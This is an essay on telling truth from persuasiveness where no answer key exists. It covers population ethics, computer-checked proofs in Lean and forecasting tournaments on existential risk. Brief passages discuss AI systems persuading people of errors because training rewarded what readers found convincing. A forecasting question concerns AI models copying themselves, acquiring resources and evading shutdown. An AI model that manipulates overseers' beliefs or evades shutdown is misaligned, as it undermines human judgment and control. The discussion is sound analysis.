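# Persuasion and truth in moral, political and other questions that have no answer key

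## Persuasion, truth and the missing answer key

Arguments can persuade people of both true and false things, and people can find out afterwards which has happened only for some questions. For example, 91 is not a prime number (a number divisible only by 1 and itself), because it equals 7 times 13. A fair argument that it is prime would still persuade many people: 91 is odd, it does not end in 5, and its digits add up to 10, so it is not divisible by 3 either. Anyone can settle the question by multiplying 7 by 13.

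One question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, is whether a larger population of less happy people is better than a smaller population of happier ones. A well-known argument that it is starts with ten billion people, all at a wellbeing level of 100. The first step adds another ten billion people at level 10, whose lives are modestly good and who take nothing from anyone. It is hard to see how this makes the world worse. The second step redistributes wellbeing so that all twenty billion live at 60. This raises their total and average wellbeing and removes the inequality, so it looks like an improvement. It follows that twenty billion people at 60 are better than ten billion at 100. Repeating the two steps enough times leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, ranked above the happy world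 at the start.

A listener who finds this persuasive can go back over the steps, look for a hidden assumption, or decide that the conclusion is so implausible that one of the steps must be wrong. Philosophers have done all of this. Some reject a step and some accept the conclusion, and nobody can settle the disagreement by showing the others a calculation. Average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing, would block the argument at once, because the ten billion newcomers lower the average from 100 to 55. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog counts the falsity of that view among the things that philosophers today plausibly know. Perhaps they do, but they know it from weighing arguments, and a convinced average utilitarian would claim to know the opposite in the same way.

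Unlike the question about populations, the question about 91 has an answer key, which is an independent source of the correct answer against which we can score people's judgments. (In machine learning it is usually called "ground truth".) The key must be independent because one compiled from the judges' own opinions could never expose their mistakes. Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves a given audience toward its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. A process tracks truth when it would tend to reach a different conclusion if the truth were different. Trial division tracks truth because it would have found no pair of factors if 91 had been prime. A proxy is something measurable, such as approval, agreement or coherence, that people use in place of truth. A proxy can be good if it rises and falls with the truth, but finding out how closely it does so normally takes an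 answer key.

### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord think that a great deal may depend on questions like the one about populations. They have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is of value before taking irreversible steps. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018) as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value before anyone sets out to settle the stars. He argues that this is a short time for a civilisation that may last billions of years. *Long reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism (the movement that MacAskill and Ord helped to start), collects proposed lengths ranging from "centuries" to a million years.

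Ord places the reflection second in a sequence of three phases, after humanity has made itself secure and before it sets about fulfilling its potential. He chose this order because, as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, people may be unable to revise their choices about what to do with the universe, and small errors could become large ones. In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 podcast *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill compares the theory that we should give people what they want with the similar theory that we should give them the best experiences. The two have much the same practical implications today, but he thinks they could imply quite different universes for a civilisation with almost no technological limits.

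Critics doubt that the phases would separate so neatly. The *Long reflection* entry summarises an objection from Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement and cognitive enhancement, which the reflection was supposed to inform. If they are right, people will have to answer some questions of value early and in a hurry. That would be a reason to care more about how reliable the arguments behind those answers are.

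In either case the work consists largely of arguments about value. MacAskill acknowledges that this is difficult because experience does not confirm moral truths, if there are any. A person who acts on a false moral belief gets no empirical feedback and can discover the mistake only through further reflection. Ord wants the discussion to "track the truth" and to reach a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a settlement that reflects who held power at the time. He says that present political discourse falls far below this standard. He also allows that some disagreement may prove intractable, in which case the aim becomes the best available compromise. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill described what the best moral arguments support as one force among many on what people believe, and "a weak force, unfortunately". He intends the long reflection to give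 those arguments more opportunity to influence people.

Advanced AI could strengthen moral reflection or overwhelm it. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that it would be reckless to instruct a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would have AI systems do moral philosophy and give people arguments, while people, at least at first, judge what is right and wrong. The outcome would then depend on how well people judge arguments from systems that argue much better than they do. Even a system that isn't hostile could lead people to agree confidently on an error, either because it is sincerely helpful but mistaken about ethics or because its training rewarded whatever readers found convincing.

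Dai (2019) discussed this danger with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, on the forum LessWrong. Shah was fairly hopeful, and thought that an AI that accepts correction and works for cautious people who care about getting philosophy right would probably take care not to corrupt their values. Dai answered that such an AI must keep asking its overseers questions, and that the questions themselves might corrupt their values. One of the two remedies Dai found most promising was to understand philosophical reasoning well enough that an AI could distinguish between "good arguments and merely persuasive arguments", but reaching that understanding is itself a philosophical problem with no answer key.

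### How often an accepted claim is true

A little arithmetic makes the problem exact. Picture a judge, a person or a model, who hears arguments for various claims and accepts or rejects each claim. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a claim that is true, *b* the probability that the judge accepts one that is false, and *p* the share of all the claims that are true. Among the claims the judge accepts, the share that is true is then

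*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose that true and false claims are equally common, and that *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.4. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the judge accepts 80 and 40, so 67% of the accepted claims are true. If the advocates of false claims then improve their rhetoric until *b* reaches 0.75, while *a* stays the same, the judge accepts 80 true claims and 75 false ones. The share of accepted claims that are true drops to 52%, barely better than chance. The judge may well feel that this is progress, since 155 of the 200 arguments are now convincing, up from 120.

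The share of claims that are true to begin with also matters. Philosophical questions often have many rival answers, of which at most one is right. If only one claim in ten is true, 18% of the claims the original judge accepts are true, and the rhetoric lowers that to 11%.

The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 2 in the original case and about 1.07 after the rhetoric improves. When *a* equals *b*, the ratio is 1 and an onlooker learns nothing from the judge's acceptance. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes being such a judge. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.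 He concluded that where false arguments convince him as well as true ones do, he should ignore how convincing they are and keep his original opinion.

Arguments are therefore worth hearing only if *a* exceeds *b*. The truth advantage is how much better arguments for true claims persuade than equally skilled arguments for false ones, and experimenters have tried to measure it on questions with known answers. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander (2017) argues that careful, good-faith debate has such an advantage. He calls this kind of debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that is stronger in the hands of whoever is right. He calls rhetoric and moving documentaries symmetric, because they serve either side equally well. He adds that the conditions for ideal debate may never occur. The idea is also difficult to apply to ethics. Alexander says that the right side in an ideal debate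 would have stronger evidence and "more compelling moral principles", among other things. People can often verify evidence. But "compelling" means nearly the same as "persuasive", and it is in doubt whether true moral principles strike people as more compelling than false ones.

With an answer key, *a* and *b* can be measured. An experimenter takes 100 true claims and 100 false ones, hides the answers from the judge, has advocates argue for every claim, and counts how many of each kind the judge accepts. At that sample size each estimate has a standard error of four or five percentage points, which more claims would reduce. She then changes the procedure, for example by adding an opponent who answers back, and counts again. If *b* falls and *a* holds steady, she keeps the change. Even a judge who accepts false claims more often than true ones is useful. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.8, 75% of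 the claims the judge rejects are true, so she can treat a rejection as evidence that a claim is true.

Without the answer key, she can see only how many claims the judge accepts. The table assumes, as before, that half the claims are true.

| *a* (true claims accepted) | *b* (false claims accepted) | All claims accepted | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |
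| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 60% | 33% |

An onlooker who knows only that the judge accepts 60% of claims cannot tell whether the judge is fairly good, useless or harmful, no matter how many more acceptances they observe. The onlooker also cannot correct the process, because a reform that makes arguments more convincing may have raised either *a* or *b*.

Logic offers a partial way around this, and it is how Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky. He read other eccentric historians and found their theories just as well supported, although they ruled one another out. If a judge accepts five claims of which at most one can be true, the judge is wrong about at least four. The conflict shows the judge that something is wrong, but not which claim is true, if any is. A judge who never accepts two conflicting claims may still be wrong every time.

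### Now, later or never

Answer keys become available at different times. Anyone can check today whether 91 is prime, but a forecast of next year's election can't be checked until the votes are counted, and a persuasive bad forecast can do harm before then. People who judge forecasts can still build up a track record, with a delay. No result is due that would settle the question about populations. We can call it a conceptual question, meaning one that has no accessible answer key and no agreed method, but on which people can still weigh arguments.

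A claim that nobody can check may still be true and reasonable to believe. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that have receded beyond the visible universe but presumably still exist. Theories of moral truth differ on whether moral questions have correct answers in the same sense. Moral realism holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them.

Agreement with later moral opinion is only a proxy for moral truth, so moving ethics into the "later" group would not give it an answer key. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill suggests judging moral theories partly by the bold claims their proponents made against the common sense of their day. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the early utilitarians, do well on this test because they argued for women's education and women's right to vote. Immanuel Kant, who thought that women had no place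 in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth, does badly. MacAskill grants that the sample is small. A larger problem is that the test relies on present-day moral opinion, which philosophers like Mill helped to form and which MacAskill himself thinks very probably contains grave errors. The thousand-year consensus that Ord hopes for would also be a proxy.

Most political disputes mix questions that have an answer key with questions that don't. *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* describes a public quarrel over gun control in which two journalists, German Lopez and Robert VerBruggen, disagreed about whether certain statistics were sound and whether better studies existed. People can check such things, and Alexander suggests that the two could have written one article together and printed only what both approved. He had seen researchers do something similar. Nyhan and Reifler had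 reported that correcting people's false beliefs made them hold those beliefs more strongly, while Porter and Wood had found the opposite. The four then ran a larger study together and found that corrections mostly did not backfire.

Even if Lopez and VerBruggen had agreed on every number, they could still have disagreed about how many prevented deaths would justify a given restriction on gun owners, and no study reports that figure. A live debate mixes the statistics with this judgment, so a speaker who is plainly right about the statistics may also persuade the audience on the judgment without offering much argument for it.

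Separating facts from value judgments takes some care, because work that looks purely factual can contain both. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, MacAskill gives the example of a man who robs a shop every morning and spends the money on heroin. A friend who inferred what was good for the man from his behaviour alone would buy him heroin. Even if an economist or an AI system had measured everybody's preferences correctly, someone would still have to decide whether to add them up equally or give extra weight to people who are badly off. The claim "this policy is better" usually combines claims about what the policy will do, whom it will help or hurt, and how much each of those effects matters. A judge can build a track record on the effects, sometimes only after years, but not on how much they matter. It is an open question whether a good record on the effects is evidence of good judgment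 about their weight.

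## Computer-checked proofs in mathematics, and what proof can do for ethics

Most mathematical claims are harder to settle than whether 91 is prime. A claim about infinitely many objects needs a proof, and for most of history other mathematicians have judged proofs by reading them and deciding whether they were convincing. Sometimes they have been wrong. A proof assistant is a program that does the part of this work that needs no judgment. AI developers mostly use one called Lean.

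### How a proof checker works

To check a theorem in Lean, a person first writes the statement in a formal language, in which every symbol has an exact definition. The proof is a separate piece of code that amounts to a chain of steps, each of which must be an axiom (a starting assumption) or follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts the proof only if every step is permitted. Anyone can write down the statement that 2 + 2 = 5, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out, but no chain of permitted steps proves it.

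The qualities that persuade a human reader don't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof. A clumsy proof passes as easily as an elegant one, and a proof with a missing step fails even if a famous mathematician wrote it. The probability that such a judge accepts a false claim, *b*, is close to zero, so nearly every claim it accepts is true, even if *a*, the probability that it accepts a true claim, is tiny. If an AI system writes a million attempted proofs and ten pass, those ten are correct, and more persuasive writing would not have helped the others pass.

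This makes passing the check a useful thing to reward. A developer can give a model a formal statement, let it make many attempts at a proof, run the kernel on each, and adjust the model to produce more attempts like the ones that passed. Nobody has to read the attempts. Similarly, on Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people review each problem before it joins the collection, and software verifies the solutions.

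The reward works only if the model cannot change the question. Lean lets users add false axioms, skip a proof with a placeholder command, and redefine the whole numbers. The community's guide therefore tells users to print the axioms a proof depends on and check that they include only Lean's three standard ones. The kernel can also have faults. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which can let a false theorem through, although its developers advertise "absolute correctness" on its website.

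### A proof that persuaded experts

The classification of finite simple groups shows how a checker compares with expert readers. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is a list of all the finite simple groups (18 infinite families and 26 exceptions), with a proof that the list is complete.

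About 100 mathematicians wrote that proof, in more than 500 articles running to some 15,000 pages. They announced it as complete in 1983, but filling one remaining gap took another 1,221 pages, published in 2004, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Very few people could check more than a part of it. *Big mathematics*, by the historian Volker Remmert and the mathematician Rebecca Waldecker, treats the classification as a case study in the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

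In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a version of the proof that Lean had checked from end to end. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean, nearly 2,900 for each page of the original. The translation exposed many errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and forgotten hypotheses. Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that it counted as more noteworthy.

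The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on a false assertion. Huxiu names one counterexample, a group called PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. The theorem is still true. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, to prove a new result, which it used to prove the theorem in a different way.

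So for forty years, experts accepted an argument with a false step in it, and they were right about the conclusion. This supports using trust and consensus as a proxy for truth, at least in this field. Mathematicians' confidence in the classification may have rested on more than the written steps, such as long searches that had found no other simple group. But people could assess the proxy in this detail only once they had a better standard to compare it with.

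### Hard to find, quick to check

The Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, concerned polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map takes three numbers and returns three others, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible within a small enough region around that point, because nearby inputs give different outputs. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere is reversible as a whole.

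On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map for which this is false. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Fable 5 and announced it in the casual social media post that gives Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* its title. The determinant of the map is −2 everywhere. If the inputs are *x*, *y* and *z*, the last of the three outputs is

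2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

For the input (0, 0, −1/4) this is 0. For (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and for (−1, 3/2, 13/2) it is −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0. The other two outputs also agree, though checking them takes a few more lines of arithmetic. Three different inputs produce the same output, so nobody can work backwards from the output to the input.

The map was hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that about 1,300 equations have to hold at once for the determinant to be constant, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed. This difficulty doesn't affect whether the counterexample is right. Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos, Hulak and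 de Queiroz verified it independently in another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). People could therefore accept the counterexample without trusting Alpöge or the model, or finding the post persuasive.

### What the check leaves open

A checker can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look correct and that Lean accepts as well-formed. But the whole numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

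Somebody would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Something milder happened when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could easily have assumed so.

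Axiom's statement of the classification depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably leave the real group off the list, making the statement false and therefore unprovable. But the proof would not expose a definition so loose that the list included groups that don't belong on it.

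The axioms also come from outside the kernel. Mathematicians broadly accept Lean's three, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice, but their reasons don't depend on the kernel.

A successful check also does not mean that anyone understands the proof. The Fields medalist Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his difficult proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean "without fully understanding the proof", according to slides from the Lean project (2026). Tao wrote the post on the Jacobian counterexample to digest a result already known to be correct, and he still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. A successful check also does not show that a theorem matters, since the kernel accepts both 2 + 2 = 4 and the classification.

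Mathematicians can tolerate these gaps because they mostly agree on the axioms and can usually tell whether a statement means what it should, but in ethics people disagree about the axioms.

### An impossibility theorem about populations

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems in population ethics. Each shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of several plausible conditions. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, gives short versions of the proofs. One of them needs only three conditions, and it tightens the argument about ten billion happy people with which we began:

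- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with the higher wellbeing is better.
- *Dominance Addition.* Making everyone better off while adding people whose lives are worth living gives an outcome at least as good as the original.
- *Inequality Aversion.* Suppose that some people are at a high level and others at a low one. If there are enough people at the low level, moving everybody to a given level in between gives an outcome at least as good.

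Together these entail what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. The proof takes three steps, shown here with numbers.

| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 100 | | |
| 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1 | at least as good | Dominance Addition |
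| 1 trillion at 2 | at least as good | Inequality Aversion |
| 1 trillion at 3 | better | Egalitarian Dominance |

Inequality Aversion guarantees only that some number of people at level 1 is large enough. With 990 billion, the middle step removes the inequality and keeps total wellbeing the same. Anyone who thinks 990 billion is too few can use a larger number, and the proof still works. If "at least as good as" is transitive, so that the comparisons can be chained together, the population of a trillion people at 3 is better than one of ten billion at 100.

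A proof checker could confirm every step of this argument, and checking is worthwhile in ethics too. Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's published proof of the theorem that Arrhenius favoured most, and could repair it only by slightly weakening the conclusion. Philosophers can settle whether the proof works, as they can with the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

Computer checks can settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they cannot settle in the same way what to believe once it does. If we take transitivity for granted, the three conditions and the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion cannot all be true, so a person's probabilities for these four claims should add up to at most 3. Someone who is 90% sure of each has a total of 3.6 and must reduce it by at least 0.6, but the theorem doesn't determine which probabilities to lower.

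Existing theories violate different conditions. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their wellbeing, implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding up. If that amount is 5, each of the 990 billion people at level 1 counts as −4, and Dominance Addition fails. Adding ten people at level 1 then counts as −40, while adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, counts as −6, so the second addition ranks higher. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Theodore Sider constructed a principle that gives the best-off people the most weight. It satisfies Dominance Addition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but violates Inequality Aversion, and Sider rejected it because it favours unequal distributions.

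Proofs can still make progress here by ruling out ways to avoid a paradox. Several philosophers had responded to earlier paradoxes by giving up the principle that adding lives worth living never makes things worse. Arrhenius's 2000 theorem derives a contradiction from other conditions, without that principle. It assumes that any two populations can be ranked, which a critic might deny. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) drops that assumption too. Its theorem is also aimed at people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. It requires them only to agree, roughly, that some number of excellent lives is better than some number of horrible ones accompanied by any number of lives barely worth living.

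The conditions are supported differently from the steps. In the 2000 paper, Arrhenius cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who finds a ban on anti-egalitarian rankings "extremely compelling". In a footnote he quotes Parfit's remark, in a referee report, that most people find it easy to believe that adding people with lives only just worth living can make things worse. Both are reports of what persuades people. The usual response is to adjust principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. The theorem is then one constraint on the fit.

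### Asking AI for more theorems

If AI systems can now write proofs on the scale of the classification, they might also write useful ones about ethics, as Michael Dickens (2026) proposes in *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* Dickens generally expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at other things, because nobody knows how to train it for philosophy or judge the results, but people can judge a proof. The hard part is finding a set of conditions whose conflict reveals something new, as the mathematics in the well-known examples is not especially difficult. An AI system can try far more combinations of conditions than a person can.

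Dickens ran a quick test in April 2026, asking Claude for a new impossibility proof in each of three sessions. One result was that being uncertain between moral theories does not avoid Arrhenius's theorem. Dickens thought this result was somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious. Another concerned value systems that give weight to both total welfare and the complaints of the worst-off individuals, and it depended entirely on how a complaint was defined. The last was that an AI agent cannot satisfy five reasonable rules of conduct at once, which turned out to be a special case of a theorem the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970.

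A reader who commented on the post was harsher, noting that the proof about moral uncertainty introduced an axiom called Agreement and never used it. The reader had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, and suggested that this was because developers cannot reward correct philosophy the way they reward correct mathematics, and because the models' training text contains a lot of bad philosophical reasoning.

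Three short sessions are thin evidence, and models have since done much harder things with proofs. Software could also help catch some of these faults, by testing whether a proof still compiles when an axiom is deleted, or whether a result follows in a few lines from Sen's theorem. But valid, new theorems are easy to produce. For example, the rule that a population is better the more people it contains contradicts the rule that it is better the fewer it contains. A model could produce thousands of valid theorems like that, and none would matter, because nobody is reluctant to give up rules like these. Arrhenius's theorems matter because their conditions are hard to give up, which a proof checker can't measure.

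A developer who wanted to reward it would need people to rate how plausible the conditions seem, and Dickens worries that training AI to be better at philosophy would make it better at persuading us of mistakes. The proposal is therefore limited to using AI as an assistant that finds and writes the proofs. People would still have to decide which condition to drop, and Dickens doesn't expect AI to be much help with that.

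## Forecasting tournaments, and forecasts that cannot be scored in time

Nobody can check an argument about next year's election step by step against agreed rules, as Lean's kernel checks a proof, and a careful forecaster will often be wrong. But once the election takes place, its result serves as an answer key. Forecasting tournaments collect many such results and use them to score the people who made the arguments.

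### Why honest forecasts score best

Tournaments usually ask for probabilities and score them with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. A common choice is the Brier score, where the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Take a forecaster who believes that a government has a 70% chance of falling this year. If she says 70%, her penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if it falls and 0.7² = 0.49 if it survives, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more decisive, the penalties become 0.01 and 0.81, and she expects 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of

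*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She cannot change the first part, and the second is zero only if she reports her belief. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she could improve her expected score by exaggerating.

One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster says 70%, and a rival says 90%, about events that happen 70% of the time. On any single question, the rival has a 70% chance of getting the better score. Over a hundred unrelated questions, the rival's chance of having the better total score is about 1%. This is why the forecasting website Metaculus recommends, in its *FAQ*, tracking scores over many forecasts and a long period.

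A long record of scored forecasts gives people a reason to weigh one forecaster's arguments more heavily than another's, even when they can't judge the arguments themselves. Scores such as the Brier score measure accuracy, so a forecaster can't improve them by being eloquent. In tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate on questions such as foreign elections and the price of gold. AI systems can build up records in the same way. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that language models were significantly worse than superforecasters. *The copier line*, a later analysis of the same benchmark, reports that the benchmark organisers' results now fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than a clear lead for AI.

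A forecaster's track record is evidence of how accurate they will be on similar questions. It is less clear how much a good record on elections within the next year should increase our trust in their forecast about the year 2100.

### A tournament about human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among them.

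Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in three more stages: in a team of similar people, in a team that mixed superforecasters with experts, and after seeing what other teams had predicted. They explained their reasoning at every stage, producing more than five million words. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped to design the tournament, says that teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers hoped this would produce high-quality debate, but the votes measured what teammates found useful, which is a proxy for the quality of the debate.

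The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the row's subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
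| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The groups agreed about asteroids and other natural causes, for which there is a long record. They disagreed most about AI, and months of argument did little to change that. Karger told 80,000 Hours that "persuasion was largely a wash". The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger is reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to persuasion, because news about AI may also have changed people's estimates.

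Some of the exchanges stalled early. An expert would cite the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Other exchanges went better. One person would point out a forgotten fact, and the other would revise a forecast.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were at less risk of embarrassing feedback. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These people also overestimated how worried others were. The explanation is plausible, but forecasts also converged very little on the short-run questions, where feedback would come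 soon. Those forecasts may have had less room to converge, since people who disagreed about the risks had made surprisingly similar ones.

Participants gave more mundane reasons in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One said they often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by then. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls.

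The institute later arranged a more structured discussion between people worried about AI and sceptics. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change somebody's mind, and estimated how much each answer would change their views. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. The two sides began about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected even the best of these questions to close the gap by only about one point.

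The numbers also depend on how the organisers ask for them. Members of the public put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%. After seeing a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, the same people gave a median of one in 30 million. Some may have picked the lowest number on the list, as several did when the researchers tried a different one. Researchers can test which way of asking gives more accurate answers about deaths by lightning, because they know the frequency, but they would have to assume that the same is true for extinction.

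### What the resolved questions settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These are not four independent tests, since one burst of progress in language models would affect all of them.

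Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts did worse. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two trivial methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still showed no clear advantage over extending the trend.

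None of this settled who was right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates. More questions resolve in 2030, and a link may appear then.

Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which forecast was better. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives, an expert who put the chance of extinction at 3% gets a Brier penalty of 0.0009, and a superforecaster who put it at 0.38% gets one of about 0.00001. Both thought survival very likely, so survival would raise the odds in favour of the superforecaster's number by less than 3%.

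### Predicting other forecasters

For questions about years after 2030, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had proposed this method for questions whose answers come too late or never come. We will never learn, for example, how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a policy that the government did not adopt.

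The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully, your best guess at their answer is your own best guess at the truth, which you find by doing the research yourself.

The weakness is that people can also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They might all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these, none of them gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same number, they can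 win only by doing it too.

It can go wrong in other ways. Forecasters may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias. Friends in different groups may collude. Someone who has read an obscure but important article may leave it out of their forecast because the other group won't have seen it. Large groups reduce this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

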